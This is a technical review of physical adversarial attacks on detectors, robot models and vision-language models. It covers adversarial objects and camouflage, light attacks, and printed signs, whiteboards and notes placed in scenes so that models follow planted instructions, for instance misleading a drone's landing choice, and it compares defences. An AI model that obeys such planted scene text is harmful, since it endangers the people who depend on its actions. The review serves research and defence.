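A simple renderer would draw the adversarial object on top of everything, including a car that should be in front of it. To prevent this, Li and colleagues check whether another object overlaps the adversarial one in the picture and lies between it and the camera on a map of the scene. If so, software outlines the nearer object and removes that area from the adversarial one.

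The table shows how far the number of detected vehicles fell when the adversarial object replaced a plain grey one. This comparison excludes most of the drop that any obstacle would cause.

| Detector | Object always in front | Realistic occlusion | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 61.3% | 45.4% | 26% |
| BEVDet4D | 53.0% | 43.8% | 17% |
| BEVFormer | 40.5% | 24.5% | 40% |

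Realistic occlusion weakened the attack on all three detectors, partly because it removed an unfair advantage. Without it, the object is always in front, so its pattern sometimes covers part of a car and works like a patch stuck to the car.

Realistic occlusion reduced the effect on BEVDet by about a quarter for a cylinder 2 metres tall, but by nearly half for a cube and a sphere about 1 metre tall. The cylinder probably kept more of its effect because it sticks out above most cars, while the cube and the sphere can disappear behind them. Without occlusion, the cube and the cylinder were about equally effective (61.1% and 61.3%), so a test in an empty scene would not have shown this difference.

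The attack did not depend much on the exact distance between the object and the vehicle. An object optimised at half a metre reduced detections by 44.4% at that distance and 40.4% at 3 metres. The distance to the camera mattered more, and the attack unexpectedly became more effective as that distance increased. Li and colleagues found that it removed 36.6% of detections within 20 metres, 78.1% between 20 and 40 metres, and 92.9% between 40 and 60 metres. This is probably because distant vehicles, like the distant pedestrians in *AdvSerial*, cover fewer pixels and are therefore easier to hide.

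An obstacle that blocks one camera's view of an adversarial object may not be enough protection if another camera still contributes the pattern to the shared map. In one physical test, an object visible only in the right-hand view disturbed detections in the left-hand view. This is a single example, though, and there are no success rates for the physical tests.

The attack depended almost entirely on colour. Optimising only the cylinder's shape lowered BEVDet's mean average precision from 0.263 with the grey cylinder to 0.252, while optimising only its colours lowered it to 0.136. Inaccurate printing can therefore weaken the attack considerably. Li and colleagues found the printed object less effective than the simulated one, which they attribute mainly to the smaller range of colours that ink can reproduce.

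### A flat pattern with objects on it

Printing and occlusion also cause problems for flat patterns. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks MolmoAct, InstructVLA and GraspVLA, three vision-language-action models that make an intermediate plan before they move. The plan may be a path, a list of steps or a box around the object to grasp. A flat pattern on the table changes this plan so that the robot carries out a different task from the one in its instructions.

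Huang and colleagues photographed a printed colour chart and trained a small network to predict how the camera would record each digital colour. They used these predictions when optimising the pattern. Without them, the printed colours differed visibly from the simulated ones, which substantially weakened the attack.

A later test used printed patterns on GraspVLA with a real robot arm. The robot was told to pick up a carrot, and the attack tried to make it pick up a knife instead.

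| Pattern | Size | Trials in which the robot completed the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 20 × 20 cm | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Objects on top | 57 × 43 cm | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Objects on top, smoother design | 57 × 43 cm | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The uncovered pattern also changed at least one step of the model's plan in 13 of 15 trials, or 87%. Comparing that figure with the 38% would overstate how much occlusion weakens the attack, because the two measure different things. The covered and uncovered patterns did about equally well on the stricter measure, completing the attacker's task.

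The objects may still have had an effect. The covered pattern had six times the area of the uncovered one, so plenty of it may have remained visible, and larger patterns generally worked better in Huang and colleagues' simulations. The uncovered pattern also had only 15 trials, so its true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 58%. A fair test would use the same large pattern with and without the objects.

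Huang and colleagues got a much clearer result in simulation. They hid part of a finished pattern, at its edge or in its centre, and measured how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Part hidden | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at the edge | 44.4% | 62.9% | 8.6% |
| 25% at the edge | 0% | 17.1% | 0% |
| 10% in the centre | 2.8% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 25% in the centre | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
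| 50%, edge or centre | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering a tenth of the pattern stopped most or all of the attacks on GraspVLA. There is no matching figure for the uncovered pattern, but in the main simulated tests GraspVLA completed the attacker's task 75.84% of the time on average. Covering 10% in the centre weakened the attacks more than covering 10% at the edge.

Interference therefore affects flat attacks too, and these flat patterns seem more fragile than Lee and colleagues' solid objects, which still attracted the gripper in 37–43% of trials with about half of their surface hidden. This may be because a solid object always hides part of itself, so optimising it over many views already makes the texture work when some of the surface is out of sight. Li and colleagues also point out this advantage. Huang and colleagues suggest adding occlusion to the optimisation of flat patterns, which might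 make them as robust as the solid objects.

The two attacks differ too much to tell how much of the gap comes from shape. Lee and colleagues' robot only had to approach the adversarial object, while GraspVLA had to pick up a particular other object. The robot's wrist camera could also move past an obstacle, whereas in Huang and colleagues' simulation a fixed share of the pattern was missing.

### Optimising against the background

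An attacker can try to prepare a texture for surroundings that it has not met before. Brown and colleagues did this in 2017 by averaging over many backgrounds. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, look for the worst background instead. Their method, PGA, camouflages vehicles against object detectors. In simplified form, it solves

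$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(M_v R(T,v) + (1-M_v)(B_v+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where *T* is the camouflage, *R*(*T*,*v*) the rendered vehicle in view *v*, *M*ᵥ its outline and *B*ᵥ the background. *L* measures how confidently the detector finds the vehicle. PGA first adds noise δ to the background to make detection easier, then changes the camouflage to make it harder again.

Suppose a detector reports a vehicle when its confidence is above 0.5, and an ordinary car scores 0.8 against a neutral background. A camouflage that lowers the score by 0.25 fails against that background, but works if a different background lowers the score by another 0.1. If background noise instead raises the score by 0.1 during optimisation, the camouflage has to lower it by more than 0.4, which is also enough to work against the neutral background.

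Lou and colleagues built their digital vehicles with Gaussian splatting, which represents objects as coloured blobs. These blobs can hide one another, or change colour with the viewing direction as they do in Hull and colleagues' CLOAK attack. Paint on a real car can't reproduce these effects, so Lou and colleagues' attack, PGA, prevents the blobs from hiding each other and keeps their colours more consistent between views.

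PGA outperformed earlier attacks on vehicle detectors in both digital and physical tests. Those tests compared whole methods, so something other than the varied background may have caused the improvement. Unlike real clutter, noise around a car doesn't hide the car, cast shadows on it or put other recognisable objects beside it. *R-PGA* (2026) addresses lighting with a relightable form of Gaussian splatting, which lets the light change separately from the surface colours.

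### Simulating several disturbances at once

During optimisation, *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies four kinds of interference in turn to each rendered picture of the vehicle: noise that grows with distance, changes in colour and contrast, soft shadows, and rectangles that hide random areas. The contrast of each colour channel varies by up to 10%, which is small compared with the difference between day and night, though a camera's automatic exposure would correct some of that difference.

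Zhang and colleagues printed the resulting textures on matte film and wrapped them around a model car. Matte film reduces glare, which would otherwise cover part of the pattern with white. They photographed the car indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. The table shows the average precision of four object detectors, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Surface of the model car | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
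|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 84.17% | 96.25% | 94.58% |
| Random texture | 80.00% | 76.25% | 87.50% | 82.50% |
| FCA, an older whole-car attack | 60.83% | 48.33% | 62.92% | 67.92% |
| 3DGAA | 32.08% | 17.92% | 35.83% | 34.58% |

The texture clearly works on a physical object, and much better than a random one. But the table combines the lighting conditions and doesn't include a 3DGAA texture optimised without the simulated interference. The evidence that simulating interference helps comes from example photographs. In these, the texture optimised without it lowered the detectors' confidence only slightly, and its effect varied with the light. The texture optimised with it caused missed or wrong detections in all four conditions. This supports the method, but a few photographs can't show how much each of the four changes contributes.

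Zhang and colleagues also report that changing both the car's shape and its colours reduced average precision from 87.21% to 7.38% in simulation. Changing only the colours, as on the model car, reduced it to 13.64%.

### How far light alone misleads a vision-language model

PGA and 3DGAA both attack detectors. For VLMs, there is better evidence on light alone, without an adversarial object. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a coloured triangle of light to each of 300 photographs. They used an automated search to choose the triangle's position, size, shape and colour for each one, aiming to make a version of CLIP mislabel the photograph. They then asked larger VLMs questions about the altered photographs.

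The triangle could cover at most about 5% of the picture. The table compares the triangle attack with three other attacks that use light or shadow. The CLIP row shows how often CLIP labelled the pictures correctly, and the other rows show how often the VLMs answered correctly.

| Model | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | Relighting | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 93% | 79% | 51% | 11% |
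| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 68% | 67% | 48% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 63% | 64% | 43% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 64% | 62% | 44% | 15% |

The effect of light on these models depends heavily on how much control the attacker has over it. Natural light lowered the three larger models' scores by at most 4 points, and shadow by at most 6. The optimised triangle lowered them by 38 to 53 points. These are older models, so current ones might do better.

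Some of the digital triangle's effect may also come from partly covering the object. Zhao and colleagues set the triangle's transparency to 50%. With ordinary blending, half of each pixel's value inside the triangle then comes from the triangle's own colour, which halves the contrast of whatever is underneath. A real lamp instead adds light to the surface, and the surface's pattern still affects how much of that light reaches the camera.

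Zhao and colleagues reproduced the attack with a torch, coloured plastic and a paper cut-out. They recorded videos of 5 to 7 seconds with phones on a tripod, and the light made several VLMs misidentify objects, in one case a backpack as a vase. But the CLIP models ranked differently than in the digital test, where OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy of the four versions. Under the real light, it was among the more resistant ones. Because the tripod was fixed, the tests don't show whether the effect would last as a camera moved.

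The small effect of natural light suggests that ordinary changes in lighting would not cause most of a VLM's errors in a test of 3D adversarial objects. Shadows need more care, since they lowered OpenAI CLIP's accuracy by 14 points without any adversarial object in the scene.

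## Objects that carry readable text

Signs, notes and whiteboards with words on them have misled VLMs from many positions without any optimised pattern, even though a whiteboard is as flat as a printed patch and the area it covers in the image shrinks by the same cosine when the camera moves to the side. Text only has to stay readable to work, while an optimised pattern has to produce particular features in the image.

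### Why words survive a change of view

Developers train VLMs on pictures of signs, labels and documents, where text appears at many sizes and slants. The models therefore learn to respond to text in the same way across views. This gives an attacker's text roughly the same tolerance to viewpoint changes that EOT gives an optimised pattern, without the attacker having to use EOT.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 VLMs on 26 fonts in four scripts. The models read the text almost perfectly and recognised its colour, but they were poor at identifying the font style. Their output seems to depend much more on the words than on the exact shapes of the letters.

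In *CHAI*, a paper for the 2026 security conference SaTML, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised signs to redirect drones and cars. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also changed the decisions of a driving system based on GPT-4o. Chinese and English signs share no letter shapes, so the effect has to come from the meaning.

They also tried an ordinary optimised patch, with full access to the model (LLaVA-1.6), on one of their tasks, in which a drone must choose a safe roof to land on. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. On the same task, signs with words succeeded in 71% of new pictures with GPT-4o and 52% with InternVL2.5-8B. The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

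Appearance still matters. GPT-4o picked the attacker's roof in 25.5% of the pictures used for optimisation when the words were well chosen and the colours were plain. Optimising the colours as well raised this to 72.8%, but with optimised colours and poorly chosen words the rate was only 6.3%.

### Where legibility ends

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how large the letters have to be. They put written requests for harmful content into digital images 1,024 pixels wide and varied the font size from 6 to 28 pixels. At 6 pixels, the four VLMs complied in 0.3–24% of cases. Compliance rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. The rate at which it levelled off depends on how often the model refuses such requests, but the font size at which it did so was about the same for all four models.

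The pinhole camera formula turns this threshold into a distance. For a font size of *h* metres, a focal length of *f* pixels and a frame that software shrinks by the factor *r*, text seen head-on stays above 10 pixels up to

$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{r f h}{10}$$

With 5 cm lettering and the 1,000-pixel focal length from the earlier examples, that distance is 5 metres in the full frame and 1.2 metres in a frame shrunk to 448 pixels. A tilt of 60 degrees halves the letters' width in the image, which could halve both distances.

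An attacker can extend the range by using fewer, larger letters. Four letters spread across a 20 cm square are each still about 8 pixels wide at 3 metres and 60 degrees, where the 5 mm stripes in the earlier example blended into grey. Enlarging the letters doesn't change the word, but an optimised pattern may no longer mislead the network if its features are that coarse.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed physical measurements in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They placed printed instructions in front of a small vehicle with a camera and sent the pictures to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ten volunteers rated the text's readability from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear).

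| View | Average success | Range across models | Readability for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 93% | 81–99% | 5 |
| 2 m | 90% | 67–98% | 5 |
| 3 m | 77% | 50–89% | 4 |
| 4 m | 60% | 36–71% | 3 |
| 5 m | 23% | 5–36% | 2 |
| 0° | 92% | 67–99% | 5 |
| 20° | 91% | 67–99% | 5 |
| 45° | 71% | 53–82% | 4 |
| 60° | 15% | 3–31% | 3 |

Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint, which is fair up to 45 degrees. At 60 degrees it mostly failed, though it did better in their simulations, where average success at that angle was 41% in one simulator and 54% in the other.

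The squeezed letters are the likely cause of the drop, because lost pixels can't explain it. Moving from 1 to 2 metres removed three quarters of the pixels and lowered the attack's success rate by 4 points, while tilting the text to 60 degrees removed only half and lowered it by 77. People found the text equally readable at 4 metres and at 60 degrees, but the attack succeeded four times as often at 4 metres, so these models apparently handle small text better than strongly slanted text.

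The scoring was generous, because any answer containing the attacker's target word counted, even if the model was only quoting the sign. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule for printed text photographed through smart glasses. In a navigation task, for example, the model had to give the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. Averaged over 12 VLMs, success fell from 27% at 1 metre to 13% at 2.5 metres, but only from 22% head-on to 19% at 45 degrees. The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, dropped from 67% to 29% with distance and from 61% to 52% with angle. Both studies found that viewing the text at 45 degrees had a limited effect on the attack, but the smart-glasses tests did not go beyond that angle.

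### Choosing where the whiteboard goes

A sign's position and orientation determine which of these views a camera gets. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with a forward-facing camera that has an 88-degree field of view. A sign flat against the side wall is in the picture only while it lies within 44 degrees of straight ahead, so its viewing angle is always at least 46 degrees. The same sign on the wall at the end of the corridor faces the camera throughout the approach.

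Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, made this choice the centre of an attack called PI3D, which they published in February 2026. The words stay fixed, and the attack searches for a placement Θ, made up of three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation. It maximises

$$J(\Theta) = Y(\Theta) - 0.3\,V(\Theta)$$

where *Y* is 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 if it doesn't, and *V* runs from 0 for a realistic placement to 1 for an impossible one. One VLM proposes four placements and judges them. To save queries, the attack estimates the score of a placement from earlier ones if it has already tried something similar.

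The victim was a different VLM, which received a picture and a request to explain it. Another model sorted the answer into one of four groups: the victim followed the sign, its description shifted towards the sign's false claim, it merely reported that the sign was there, or the sign had no effect. Only the first two counted as successful attacks.

Li and Chen used three virtual settings: an office, a home and a suburban street. On the robot route, the camera stopped at 50 points along straight lines and took pictures in eight directions at each. The human route consisted of 400 frames from someone moving freely through the scene. The table compares PI3D with a method that accepts the first placement a VLM suggests.

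| Model choosing the placement | Model under attack | Route | First placement | PI3D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Robot | 51.8% | 63.4% | 11.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Human | 54.1% | 65.7% | 11.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Robot | 46.4% | 66.5% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human | 52.8% | 64.9% | 12.1 points |
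| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Robot | 32.5% | 61.5% | 29.0 points |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human | 28.8% | 57.5% | 28.7 points |

Placement matters, but much of the gain comes from making repeated attempts. A method that refined one placement up to four times, mainly to make it look realistic, came within 2 to 13 points of PI3D.

The figures of 61.5–66.5% for the robot route cannot be the share of the route along which one whiteboard misleads the model. The camera has a 90-degree field of view and turns in eight directions, and a given object is in view in only two of them, so one fixed board could succeed in at most 25% of all the pictures. Either Li and Chen counted only pictures with the board in view, or they chose a new placement for each picture. The second is more likely, because their published algorithm takes a single camera frame and returns a single placement. The sample placements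 in their instructions to the planning model are 2 to 3 metres ahead and turned by at most 25 degrees, where text is usually easy to read.

The results are good evidence that a well-placed board works in many parts of a building or street, but weaker evidence that a single board keeps working as the camera moves past it.

#### Real whiteboards

For the physical test, a VLM described where the board should go, and the researchers put it there by hand. The attack succeeded in 55.8% of pictures with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged across the two models, success was lowest outdoors (50.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 43.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash), although with GPT-4o-mini it was lower in the office (46.5%).

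These figures come from 216 pictures, including digitally altered copies with five kinds of change, such as blur or rotation. If every photograph had one copy of each kind, there were only 36 originals, and the margin of error would be about 16 points. The differences between settings could then easily be due to chance.

All the attacked models are old by now. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the two Gemini models became generally available in 2025. GPT-5 only chose placements, so the results don't show whether the sign would have misled it.

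### Why a real board passes a consistency check

Li and Chen tested several defences. Two added a warning to the model's instructions, one looked for geometric faults such as floating objects, and one compared successive frames.

| Defence | Success against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Success against GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in the picture | 48.6% | 43.4% |
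| Prompt to find and disregard planted commands | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Check for geometric faults | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Multi-view consistency check | 50.9% | 50.4% |

They also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word whenever a picture contained instructions. It missed every attack and wrongly flagged 13.9% of the clean pictures.

The multi-view check tests whether the position, size and orientation of the text change naturally as the camera moves. This should catch words pasted over the image, but text on a real board passes because the board is physically present and the text changes exactly as the board's plane requires. Extra views only repeat the error, as they do in a majority vote.

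The check still lowered success by 12 to 15 points, and the geometric check lowered it by 22 to 26. One reason may be that PI3D tolerates odd placements. Its formula gives 0.7 to a successful board in an impossible position and 0 to a perfectly realistic board that fails. In one example, a board floating in mid-air in the virtual home fooled the model. A real board hung on a wall has no impossible placement to detect, so both checks would probably help less outside a simulator.

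### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues kept the sign's position mostly fixed and searched for its words and colours, in an attack that needed only the target's answers. A language model generated short commands, using the target's answers as feedback, and built up a list. A second search then looked for the combination of command and colours that worked in the most training pictures.

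The tests of the signs covered three systems: the landing drone, a driving assistant and a drone that searches for a particular police car. The success rates below are for pictures the attack had not used in its search, and for printed signs placed in front of a small robot car.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
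| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

For GPT-4o, nearly all of the attack's success is a gain over the tests with no sign. InternVL2.5-8B often made the attacker's preferred error even without a sign, so its gain in the driving test was only 18 points. The no-sign tests also left out the object that carried the sign, so they don't show what a blank sign would do.

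The drone pictures were taken from many heights, distances and angles, but the attack pasted its signs into the finished images, so these tests have the same weakness as other overlays. The tests with printed signs avoid this problem. In those, the researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the vehicle and sign, but they don't give success rates by angle or distance.

A flight simulation comes closest to testing one sign along a whole path. The drone chose between two roofs and, without a sign, always landed on the safe one. With a sign on the dangerous roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, although its height and viewing angle changed throughout the flight. Every run used the same flight path, so the result covers only one approach, and a sign on a roof tends to face a camera above it.

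### Reading a note and following it

A sign can fail as an attack even when every letter is clear. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) studied this with a camera fixed above a table. A VLM had to plan how a robot arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, while a printed note on the table carried a conflicting instruction. The study tested 20 such notes and one harmless one, with three table arrangements and three versions of the operator's command. Each combination was repeated ten times on each of three models, giving 5,670 trials from only 63 different photographs. The arm didn't move during the trials.

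Samarakoon and colleagues split success into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{mention})$$

The first is how often the model's stated reasoning mentions the note, and the second is how often the model follows a note it mentions.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
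| Follows a note it mentions | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack success | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| With an instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| With a second query to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| With all detected text masked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless note never caused any of the errors the attackers wanted, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. Notes posing as official or safety messages succeeded in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. All the notes were at about the same distance and angle, so viewpoint does not explain these large differences. Moving the camera away would mainly lower the first factor. A success rate that falls with distance can therefore start from very different levels, depending on how readily the model follows text it has read.

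The attack's success also depends on the task. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant model here, but the larger Qwen3-VL-235B was the most vulnerable in the smart-glasses tests. Simple instructions to ignore text also helped much more at the sorting table than against PI3D. A robot sorting fruit doesn't need the note, but a model describing a room has good reason to use the signs in it. Masking all text stops the attack in both cases, but it would also hide exit signs and medicine labels.

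### What happens to the claim that flat attacks fail

These results contradict the claim in its broadest form. Flat text worked in about 70% of Ling and colleagues' pictures at 45 degrees, and in 90% at 2 metres. Flat patches made for a single view often have a much narrower range, so flatness alone can't explain that limit. The stop-sign pictures that worked from the side support the same conclusion.

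The claim that flat patches lose their effect when the viewpoint changes is better supported for text at steep angles. Text lost most of its effect at around 60 degrees from head-on, close to the angle where optimised flat patches became less successful in simulation. A solid object can overcome this limit even without an optimised texture. If a box has the same words on all four upright sides, a distant camera at its height always sees at least one side at 45 degrees or less from head-on.

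A sign may not need to work from every side, though. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the name of an object in simulated homes, where a robot had to find that object and carry it somewhere. The robot used CLIP to label what it saw and stored the labels in a 3D map. Once a sticker had made CLIP confidently mislabel something, the wrong label stayed in the map after the sticker was out of view, and the robot sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object.

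The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, with no control over the viewing angle. The researchers selected these from 1,199 episodes to exclude failures that the robot would have had anyway. They had also modified the robot so that CLIP could override its original detector, which does not respond to text in this way. The rate is therefore weak evidence about other household robots. But the attack shows how a flat sign that works from only a narrow range of views can do lasting harm. If a system stores what it reads, one clear view along the route may be enough.
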